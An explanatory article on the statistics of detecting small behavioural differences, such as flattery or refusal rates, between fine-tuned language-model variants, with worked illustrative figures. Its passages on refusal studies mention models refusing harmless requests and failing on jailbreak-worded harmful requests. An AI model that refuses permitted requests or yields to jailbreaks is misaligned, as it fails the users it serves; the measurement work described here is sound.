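# Detecting small behavioural differences between fine-tuned model variants

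## What it means for two fine-tuned models to differ

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning then trains it further to be an assistant with a particular manner and particular limits. The companies that build these assistants now write a document describing the behaviour they want, train a model to match it, and occasionally revise it. After a revision, they want to know whether the new model behaves differently from the old one and whether the revision caused the difference. These differences are often a few percentage points, and chance alone can produce gaps of that size in training and testing.

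A value specification is a document in which a developer describes the behaviour it wants training to instil in a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document a Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

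### From a document to a model

A specification has no effect on a model until somebody turns it into training data or a training signal. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a grader model compares two responses to each prompt in a database and picks the one that better fits a principle of the form "Choose the response that is more X". A preference model learns from these choices to score responses, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its responses score higher.

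Anthropic has since added other training methods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes training the model on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that act in accordance with it, which the model learns from much as it learned from ordinary text earlier in training. Example conversations and reinforcement learning follow. In one set of conversations, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma, and Claude drafts an answer, then rewrites it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of a set of staged dilemmas, compared with about 1% when they included it.

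The constitution was the same both times, so comparing two specifications means little unless the rest of the procedure stays fixed. A specification's text also doesn't settle how a model will behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target and gives reasons why the company's models fall short of it. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The effect of a revision on a model therefore has to be measured, because comparing the two documents will not reveal it.

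A training recipe is everything the developer chooses before a run: the starting model, the data, the specification, the method and the settings. A training run is one execution of a recipe and yields one model. Two runs of the same recipe generally yield different models, because training involves random choices. The seed is the number that fixes those choices, because the software's random-number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.

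The seed controls different things in different training methods. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, and the seed set the starting values of a small set of added weights and the order of the training examples. Order matters because each batch of examples changes the weights slightly and the next batch's update depends on the changed weights, so a different order produces different final weights. In reinforcement learning, random draws also determine which responses the model tries. Researchers pick seeds arbitrarily, often 42, and don't regard the choice as part of the values a model learns.

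### From a behaviour to a rate

To measure a behaviour such as flattery, a tester needs a set of questions, the model's answers to them, and a rule for deciding which answers show the behaviour. The rate is the number of answers that show it divided by the number of questions. The 19% and 1% above are both rates in this sense.

The following example, and every calculation based on it, is invented for illustration. A developer trains model A on specification A, then revises the specification's passage on flattery to produce specification B and trains model B on that. The test has 500 questions in which a user asks for an opinion on, for example, a weak business plan. A judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's answers, marks each reply as flattering or not. Model A flatters users on 100 questions (20%) and model B on 85 (17%). The developer reports that the new specification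 reduced flattery by 3 percentage points.

### Three claims inside that report

The developer's sentence can mean any of the following:

1. These two models differ on these 500 questions.
2. These two models differ on questions of this kind.
3. The two specifications produce different models.

The exact versions are short. Write $r_m(q)$ for the probability that model $m$ flatters the user when it receives question $q$. The first claim is that the average of $r_A(q) - r_B(q)$ over the 500 questions is not zero. The second takes the same average over the whole population of similar questions, from which the 500 are a sample. For the third, write $\theta$ for the rate that a recipe yields on average, over all the questions and also over all the seeds:

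$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{seeds}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}}\left[r_m(q)\right]$$

The third claim is that $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ differ when the two recipes are the same apart from the specification. This claim concerns the recipes rather than the particular models A and B, each of which is a single draw from its recipe.

Earlier papers have studied both boundaries between these claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. In its data, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam,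 Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained Google's language model BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orderings. They distinguish conclusions about an artifact (the one model tested) from conclusions about the procedure that made it. They point out that most published results on BERT rested on a small number of released artifacts.

The second claim can be true when the third is false. Suppose the developer retrains model A on its own specification, changing only the seed, and the new model, A′, flatters the user on 85 of the same 500 questions. Suspecting a fluke of the questions, the developer writes 50,000 more of the same kind, and the gap persists, with A flattering on 20% and A′ on 17%. The first two claims are now true of A and A′. The models have different habits, and a user who dislikes flattery has a reason to choose A′. The third claim is false, because both models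 were trained on the same specification. Yet the figures are the same as those the developer had for A and B. More questions would not distinguish the two cases, because that would require results from other models that nobody has trained.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a version of this experiment after several weeks of treating small differences between their models as effects of the training data. They trained one configuration with three seeds, and average scores on a 1,000-question Greek test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random answering did not contribute. The choice of questions is also an unlikely explanation, since they estimated the margin from that source at 3.4 points either way. They concluded that every claim they had made assumed that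 running a recipe twice would give the same score, which they had never checked. Accuracy is not a value, but behavioural rates can also vary between seeds. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of refusals, matched recipes under two seeds differed by up to 8 points in how often the models refused harmless requests.

The third claim is still attainable. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, wrote two specifications that justify the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by American culture. They trained a version of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both versions on the same conversations about cheese. The affordability version came to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the American-culture version endorsed more pro-American political positions. They used four training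 seeds and based their error bars on the variation among those runs, so the comparison is between recipes. They call the example a toy, and they designed the two specifications to produce different behaviour. Rewording a few paragraphs in a long document would presumably change a model much less.

### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value

Each of the three claims is about a value that we can't observe directly and have to estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For a rate on $n$ questions, it is usually calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the individual results by $\sqrt{n}$. For yes-or-no results, this gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the rate. In the illustrative pair, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.80/500}$, or about 1.8 percentage points, for model A and about 1.7 percentage points for model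 B.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated measurements. It usually extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Model A's interval runs from 16.5% to 23.5% and model B's from 13.7% to 20.3%. The overlap between them doesn't settle whether the models differ, because the difference has its own standard error. If the two sets of results are independent, the square of that standard error is the sum of the squares of the two models' standard errors. The 3-point difference then has a standard error of about 2.5 points and a 95% interval from −1.8 to 7.8 points. This calculation is crude because both models answered the same questions, and comparing their results question by question can often give a narrower interval.

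The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. For the illustrative pair, the same crude calculation gives a p-value of about 0.22, so two models with equal rates would show a gap at least this wide in roughly one test out of five. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. People often misread p as the probability that there is no difference, but a value of 0.22 does not mean that A and B are 22% likely to be the same, nor does it show that they are the same.

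All three terms depend on what is repeated in an imagined series of repetitions. The formula above assumes a fresh draw of 500 questions for the same two models, which suits the second claim. For the first claim, its intervals are too wide. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the Keller publication, shows in a chart that they are much wider than a fixed set of questions warrants. For the third claim, the intervals are too narrow, because every repetition uses the same two trained models and so leaves out the variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that this variation was roughly twice the size of the question margin in their own setting, and they remark that papers with one number per configuration account only for the question margin.

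Answer noise is variation in a model's answers to the same question. It makes even the first claim uncertain when each model answers once, with some randomness. Question noise is variation due to which questions were drawn. Run-to-run variation is the spread among models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. Rewording the questions and mistakes by the judge can also change the measured difference.

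### One model for each constitution

A 2023 experiment comes closer than most to the invented pair. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the 275 statements that survived moderation into a "Public" constitution. They kept the statements with the broadest agreement across two opinion groups, and stopped at 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own "Standard" constitution. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The Public one put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more of its rules described good conduct rather than bad conduct to avoid.

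The team then used Constitutional AI to train one model on each constitution. The models had the same pre-training data, human feedback on helpfulness, settings, number of training steps, mix of prompts and random seeds. The researchers kept these the same to help ensure that any differences "could only be attributable to differences in the constitutions".

On most measures, there was little difference to explain. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. For the other two rows, human raters chat with two models at once and pick the better response at each turn. The researchers convert the win rates into Elo scores, the rating scale used in chess, with an older model, Claude Instant 1.2, fixed at zero.

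| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The models' harmlessness scores differ by 22 points, which on the conventional Elo scale means the higher-scoring model wins about 53 comparisons in 100. The original table labels this row "Harmfulness", but the text treats a higher score as better. Huang and colleagues call the difference "only just statistically significant" but still describe the models as equivalent in their conclusion. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a company post with the same title as their paper, reports no significant differences in either Elo score. The table does not define its ± sign, and the significance of the difference depends on what it means. Assuming the two scores are independent,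 p is about 0.08 if the margins are standard errors and below 0.001 if they are 95% confidence intervals. That assumption is doubtful because both scores depend on comparisons with the same third model.

Two other tests did separate the models. BBQ consists of questions with too little information to answer, and measures whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The Public model had the lower bias score in all nine social categories, from age to socioeconomic status, though this agreement is weaker evidence if the categories are not independent. Anthropic called the difference "clear but small". OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. The Public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group. The authors suspect that it declined to answer more often, which makes its answers less like a person's.

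Some of the evidence points to the constitutions specifically. The drop in bias was especially large for disability, and the Public constitution has a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities that the Standard one lacks. An accident of training would be unlikely to produce that match. However, the drop was also especially large for physical appearance, and the authors offer no such explanation for it. When they presented both models with principles found only in the Public constitution, the Public model tended to agree and the Standard model tended not to. Two of the authors wrote those prompts after reading both documents, aiming to draw out differences, so the replies are more useful as an illustration of the contrast than as a measurement of it.

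To hold everything else equal, Anthropic trained both models on the same database of prompts. It later judged this "likely a mistake", since some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. A grader cannot reward adherence to a principle if no prompt calls for it, so the experiment may have understated the Public constitution's potential effect.

The evidence for the third claim comes from one trained model on each side. Without a second Standard model trained from another seed, we can't tell how differently two models with the same constitution would have scored on the bias test. The shared seeds were meant to guard against this problem, but whether they suffice depends on how much of the random variation between training runs a shared seed removes.

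## Noise from sampled answers and from the choice of questions

Once training has finished, models A and B are fixed, which rules out run-to-run variation. If a tester then repeats the flattery test with fresh questions, answer noise and question noise can still change the measured gap.

### Splitting the variance

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same business plan can therefore get a flattering reply one time and a frank one the next. As before, $r(q)$ is the probability that a model flatters the user on question $q$.

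Score a reply 1 if it flatters and 0 if it doesn't. On a single question, the variance of that score is $r(1-r)$, which is zero when the model always behaves the same way and largest when $r$ is one half. The average of this quantity over all questions is the answer noise. The probability $r$ also differs from question to question, and its variance is the question noise. By the law of total variance, the two add up to the whole:

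$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_q[r(q)]}_{\text{question noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[r(q)(1-r(q))]}_{\text{answer noise}}$$

We can check this for yes-or-no scores. If $p$ is the average of $r$, the question term is $\mathbb{E}[r^2]-p^2$ and the answer term is $p-\mathbb{E}[r^2]$, so they sum to $p-p^2$.

In the illustrative pair, model A has a flattery rate of 20% and a total variance of 0.16. That variance is all answer noise if the model flatters with probability 0.2 on every question, and all question noise if it always flatters on a fifth of the questions and never on the rest. With one answer to each of 500 questions, the tester sees about 100 flattering replies and calculates a standard error of 1.8 points in either case, so can't tell which one applies.

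The distinction matters when the tester considers asking each question several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a measured rate on $n$ questions with $K$ answers to each:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}_q[r] + \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r(1-r)]}{K}\right)$$

More answers per question shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both. In Miller's example, $r$ ranges evenly from 0 to 1, so question noise is 1/12 and answer noise is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. The tester also has to average the $K$ answers into one score per question before calculating a standard error. Treating ten answers to each of 500 questions as 5,000 independent results makes the standard error too small whenever $r$ varies between questions.

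Error bars for a claim about these particular 500 questions need to include only the answer noise, but a claim about questions of this kind also requires the noise from the choice of questions. Error bars sometimes leave one of these out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises published intervals that come from repeated runs on the same questions. Wang imagines two models whose answers never vary, one correct on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and the other on 52. Repeating the test would give the same scores and an error bar of zero, but on a new set of 100 questions each score would typically move by about 5.

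Repeated runs measure answer noise, which Wang estimates by calculating the variance within each question and then averaging across questions. This is much more precise than using the spread of a few overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, the variance of the estimate was about 500 times smaller.

### Comparing the models question by question

The crude standard error for the illustrative pair, 2.45 points, treated the two sets of results as independent. They probably aren't, because a question that tempts model A into flattery will often tempt model B too. A paired comparison takes this into account. The tester subtracts B's score from A's on each question, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and works with those differences:

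$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

When the models tend to flatter on the same questions, the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference falls. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no new data.

Suppose the 500 illustrative questions divide as follows:

| | B flatters | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
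| A flatters | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A does not | 35 | 365 | 400 |
| Total | 85 | 415 | 500 |

If the two models flattered independently, we would expect both to flatter on about 17 questions, but both do so on 50. The covariance is $0.10 - 0.20 \times 0.17 = 0.066$. The variance of the difference is therefore $0.160 + 0.141 - 0.132 = 0.169$, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.169/500}$, or 1.84 points. The difference divided by its standard error, called $z$, is about 1.6, which gives a p-value of 0.10 and a 95% interval from −0.6 to 6.6 points. Pairing has reduced the standard error, but two equally flattering models could still fairly easily produce a difference this large.

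McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, reaches the same answer from two of the four counts. It uses only the 85 questions on which the models disagree. If the models had equal rates, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. So the calculation is

$$z = \frac{50-35}{\sqrt{50+35}} \approx 1.63$$

and the p-value is again 0.10. The exact coin-toss probabilities, without the normal approximation, give about 0.13. Wang uses the same calculation under the name of the sign test, and shows that it agrees closely with the paired standard error whenever the difference between the models is small.

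The 415 questions on which the models agree have no effect on McNemar's test. This means that the two overall rates don't determine whether a difference is significant. In every row of the next table, which is also illustrative, A flatters on 100 questions and B on 85:

| Only A flatters | Only B flatters | Standard error (points) | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 68 | 2.45 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 35 | 1.84 | 0.10 |
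| 32 | 17 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.003 |

If a developer publishes only "20% and 17%", readers cannot tell which row applies. Releasing the score on each question would let them work it out.

### Why similar variants gain most

Repeated answers become more valuable once the comparison is paired. With $K$ answers from each model, the squared standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}_q[r_A - r_B] + \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r_A(1-r_A)] + \mathbb{E}_q[r_B(1-r_B)]}{K}\right)$$

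Two variants that share a starting model and most of their training data will have similar probabilities of flattery on most questions, so $r_A - r_B$ stays close to zero and the question noise nearly cancels. The answer noise doesn't cancel, because each model draws its answers independently. Even two sets of answers from model A would differ on some questions. Sampling more answers per question can therefore reduce most of the noise that remains after pairing.

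Suppose, in the same example, that repeated sampling shows answer noise accounts for 0.14 of the 0.169 variance. Sampling ten answers per question from each model would then lower the standard error from 1.84 points to 0.93. A 3-point gap would be more than three standard errors wide, but the gap might change with more samples, since the original 100 and 85 came from one answer per question.

Wang measured these quantities on more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly with tests of mathematics and programming. Paired answer noise usually exceeded paired question noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half of the part due to answers. For HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these figures for a typical pair of models near 50% accuracy:

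| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Either change alone helps modestly, and the two together help far more. The last column gives the smallest observed difference that would be significant. A true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time, so a planned experiment needs this threshold to be smaller than the difference it is meant to detect.

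One of Wang's cases is close to a comparison of variants, with two models trained separately from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training. Wang tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and one model stayed ahead throughout training. Wang found no meaningful difference with an unpaired analysis and a $z$ of 1.7 with a paired one. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised $z$ to 3.5, but this mixes slightly different models, so the 3.5 applies to a stretch of training more than to a finished model. The standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from sampled answers.

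Readers who have only the published rates can also use Wang's rule of thumb that, on many tests, the paired standard error with one answer per question roughly equals the standard error of a single model's score. The illustrative pair happens to fit, with a paired standard error of 1.84 points and a standard error of 1.8 for model A alone.

All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the findings may not hold for flattery or refusal. The balance between answer noise and question noise also depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise dominated at a sampling temperature of 0.8, but question noise dominated at 0.2. When enough answers are averaged, a model that is right 61% of the time on every question is statistically significantly better than one that is right 60% of the time, but statistics can't settle whether that one-point difference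 matters.

### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. Miller advises against using this setting to remove answer noise unless the model will also run at temperature zero in use.

One objection to using temperature zero is that it changes the quantity being measured. Suppose the model answers a question with a single word, true or false. If it picks the right word with probability 0.6 at normal temperature, it always does so at temperature zero, and if the probability is 0.4, it never does. In Miller's example, where these probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, question noise triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question was already 1/4, so the tester gains nothing and can no longer reduce the variance by asking each question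 again. The average score can also change, rising from 2/3 to 3/4 in expectation when the probabilities range evenly from 1/3 to 1.

When a model's whole answer is one token, Miller recommends using the probability of that token as the score. This removes the noise from sampling answers without distorting the score. It doesn't work for longer answers, such as a flattering paragraph.

Setting the temperature to zero also does not make output repeatable on ordinary systems. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on text one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the top two candidates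 were nearly tied. Rerunning the sequences one at a time gave identical results. Even rare changes matter because one changed token can alter everything after it. When the researchers had a small model write out solutions to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

The effect on scores depends on the test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the twelve of 9 points on a short mathematics competition and 1 point on MATH500, which is a third of the gap in the illustrative pair. They recommend random sampling with several runs and error bars where feasible, and higher numerical precision otherwise. *Beyond Reproducibility*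 (2026), a token-level study, found that rounding hardly affects tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives repeatable output, even at higher temperatures, if the user supplies a seed for each request. The software runs about 34% slower on average. But a repeatable answer is still a single draw from the model's possible answers, and another seed would give another draw. Using the same seed for both variants doesn't reliably help either. Wang calls a fixed seed "brittle" because it reproduces answers only from exactly the same model. If a variant's probabilities differ slightly, the same random number can select a different token, after which the two replies diverge.

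Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's replies to the same request receive different labels. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1, the five replies to a request received more than one label for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature zero, this still happened for 5% to 12% of requests.

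The judge caused some of those changes. Qwen 2.5, one of the four models, gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests at temperature zero, and the judge labelled the replies inconsistently for 9 of them. The same thing happened on 1 request in 643 for Llama 3.1. Larsen couldn't run this check on the other two models, so the temperature-zero figures combine variation in the answers with variation in the scoring.

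Stability varied with the type of request. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1, about 89% of requests for copyrighted material fell below Larsen's threshold for stability, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. The $r(1-r)$ term predicts such differences, since answer noise is greatest where the model is undecided. Revisions to a specification presumably often concern such unclear cases, so a test aimed at the revised passage may be noisier than a general one.

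Larsen concludes that testing each request once is unreliable. For Llama 3.1 at temperature 1, one reply's label matched the majority label of five replies on 90.3% of requests. The mismatches matter a great deal when judging how the model treats a particular request, but the overall refusal rate is steadier because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Even if 24% of the 876 requests each had a 50% chance of refusal and the rest never changed, answer noise would give the rate a standard error of only about 0.8 points. The difference between two such models would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is large enough to matter when measuring a 3-point improvement.

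### Questions that come in groups

Every formula so far assumes that the tester drew the questions independently. But many test sets contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or the same question in ten languages. If model A does unusually well on one question in a group, it will probably do well on the others, so each extra question from that group adds less information than an unrelated one would.

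Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. For a paired comparison, write $d_i$ for the difference between the models on question $i$ and $\bar d$ for the average difference. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups } c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a group before squaring, so deviations that share a sign accumulate and increase the standard error. If the deviations are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary paired formula.

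The correction can be large. Miller calculated standard errors with and without it for single-model scores, using Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correction roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled, and on RACE-H it rose by only a tenth.

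A rougher formula from survey research is useful before any data exist. If each group has $m$ questions and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. Suppose the 500 flattery questions are 50 scenarios with ten versions of each, and the differences between A and B have a correlation of only 0.1 within a scenario. The factor is then 1.9, which raises the standard error from 1.84 to 2.53 points, lowers $z$ from 1.6 to 1.2, and more than cancels the benefit of pairing.

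Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score varies when mathematics problems share templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Intervals that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time.

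Clustering corrections also need enough groups. Qiu resampled whole templates, which is the simulation counterpart of Miller's formula, and with ten templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two software projects and zero with 40 tasks from one, since a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu therefore estimates the correlation $\rho$ from earlier results that cover more groups and uses it to widen the interval. For simple accuracy, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. However, Qiu studied the scores of individual models, and the correlation could be much higher or lower for the difference between two variants.

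### Small test sets

The rule of 1.96 standard errors on each side assumes that an average follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem guarantees this only approximately, and only when there are many independent results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many tests are too small for this approximation to be reliable. They simulated tests with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

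The failure is clearest for rare behaviours. Suppose 30 of the illustrative questions concern users' poems and model B flatters on none of them. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 30 questions cannot prove that B never flatters users about their poems.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval moves the centre away from the observed rate $\hat p$ and never collapses to a point:

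$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 0 out of 30, the interval runs from 0% to about 11%. The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, which states how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate was equally plausible and the model flattered on $x$ of $n$ questions, the updated distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(1+x,\,1+n-x)$, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 0 out of 30, this also gives an upper limit of about 11%. They extend the Bayesian method to grouped questions and to paired comparisons, where it estimates both models' rates and the correlation between them. In their simulations of small paired tests, it came closer to the stated coverage than the alternatives they tried.

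Those simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because in the main experiments Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method takes as its prior. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, though this problem faded as the number of questions grew, and the method still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation. They decline to name a number of questions above which the normal approximation is safe. At 500 questions and a rate of 20%, the choice of method makes little difference. Model A's interval is 16.5% to 23.5% with the normal approximation and 16.7% to 23.7% with Wilson's formula.

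A paired comparison of two variants depends on the number of questions where they disagree, which can be small even when the test set is large. Suppose two models disagree on only 8 of 500 questions, with the first flattering on 7 of them and the second on 1. McNemar's formula gives a $z$ of 2.1 and a p-value of 0.03, which looks significant. But the exact probability of a split at least this lopsided in eight tosses of a fair coin is 0.07. With only a handful of disagreements, the exact calculation is the one to use.

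## How much two runs of the same recipe differ

The error bars in the previous section treat models A and B as fixed, so they leave out run-to-run variation. Several research groups have trained models repeatedly with the same recipe and measured how much the resulting models differ. The differences are often as large as the 3-point gap in the illustrative pair, and sometimes much larger.

### From a new seed to a different model

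Training changes a model's weights in thousands of small steps. In its simplest form, each step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t, b_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $b_t$ is the batch of examples at that step, $g$ is the direction in which the error on the batch rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. A difference in $w_t$ carries over into every later step and usually grows. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started three runs of a model with 1 billion parameters from identical weights, with the same seed and settings, so only rounding in the processors could make them differ. The weights differed by a few parts in a million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. Runs with different seeds differ from the start, in their initial weights, their first batch of examples, or both.

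Researchers disagree about which of those two matters more. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024) lists earlier experiments with opposite results. It also lists one in which changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much disagreement between finished networks as any other source of randomness.

Two runs of the same recipe can produce models that are equally good at the task they trained on. When Chang and colleagues compared full-length training runs on the same body of text, the models' errors in predicting new text were within 1% of each other. After identical fine-tuning, the models still differed in which harmful requests they refused. Training can reach low error on the training examples with many different sets of weights, and these can produce different answers to questions unlike those examples.

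### Why more questions do not help

Write $u_A$ for the distance between model A's true flattery rate and the average over all the models that recipe A could produce, and $u_B$ for the same distance in model B. The measured gap is then

$$\text{gap} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + (u_A - u_B) + e$$

where $e$ is the error due to the choice of questions and the sampled answers. If the two runs are independent and each recipe has a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the squared standard error of the gap is

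$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = 2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

with $v$ the variance of the paired difference on one question, which was 0.169 in the illustrative pair. Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term.

The tester can't tell from the test results how large the first term is, because $u_A - u_B$ is the same whichever questions the tester draws. Estimating $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ takes at least two runs of the same recipe.

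Sampling more answers from one model takes much less compute than retraining it with several seeds, but it is no substitute. *SHARD* (2026) presents a method for making models both safe and helpful. Its researchers didn't have the resources to retrain every model with several seeds, so they sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts from two finished models. The results varied by a few points, much less than the effects they reported. They acknowledge that this doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

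### Refusals in 150 small models

Chang and colleagues made the largest measurement. They started with 75 base models, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Another project had trained these on 25 different bodies of text, with three seeds for each. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety fine-tuning twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model then answered 3,212 harmful requests, worded to get past its refusals, 20 times each. A judge marked which answers were refusals, and the failure rate is the share that were not.

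The researchers then split the variance of the failure rate among its sources. They repeated the analysis with a second judge, and also on harmless requests, where a refusal counts as a failure. The first three rows below are standard deviations in percentage points.

| | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, second judge | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
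| Base model, same text | 2.7 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuning seed, same base model | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Single models in the wrong order | 23.4% | 26.5% | 28.3% |

Answer noise added only 0.15 points on the harmful requests, since each model gave more than 64,000 answers. The first judge overcounts failures, so its points don't measure behaviour exactly. The base model clearly contributes more than the fine-tuning seed on the harmless requests, but the data don't establish which contributes more on the harmful ones.

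The last row of the table shows how this variation affects a comparison. Suppose a researcher compares two bodies of text to see which leads to fewer failures, but tests only one model trained on each. Chang and colleagues checked every such comparison against the averages of all six models per text. On the harmful requests, the single models ranked the two texts in the opposite order from the averages 23.4% of the time. This happened 45% of the time when the averages were less than 1 point apart, and less than 1% of the time when they were at least 8 points apart.

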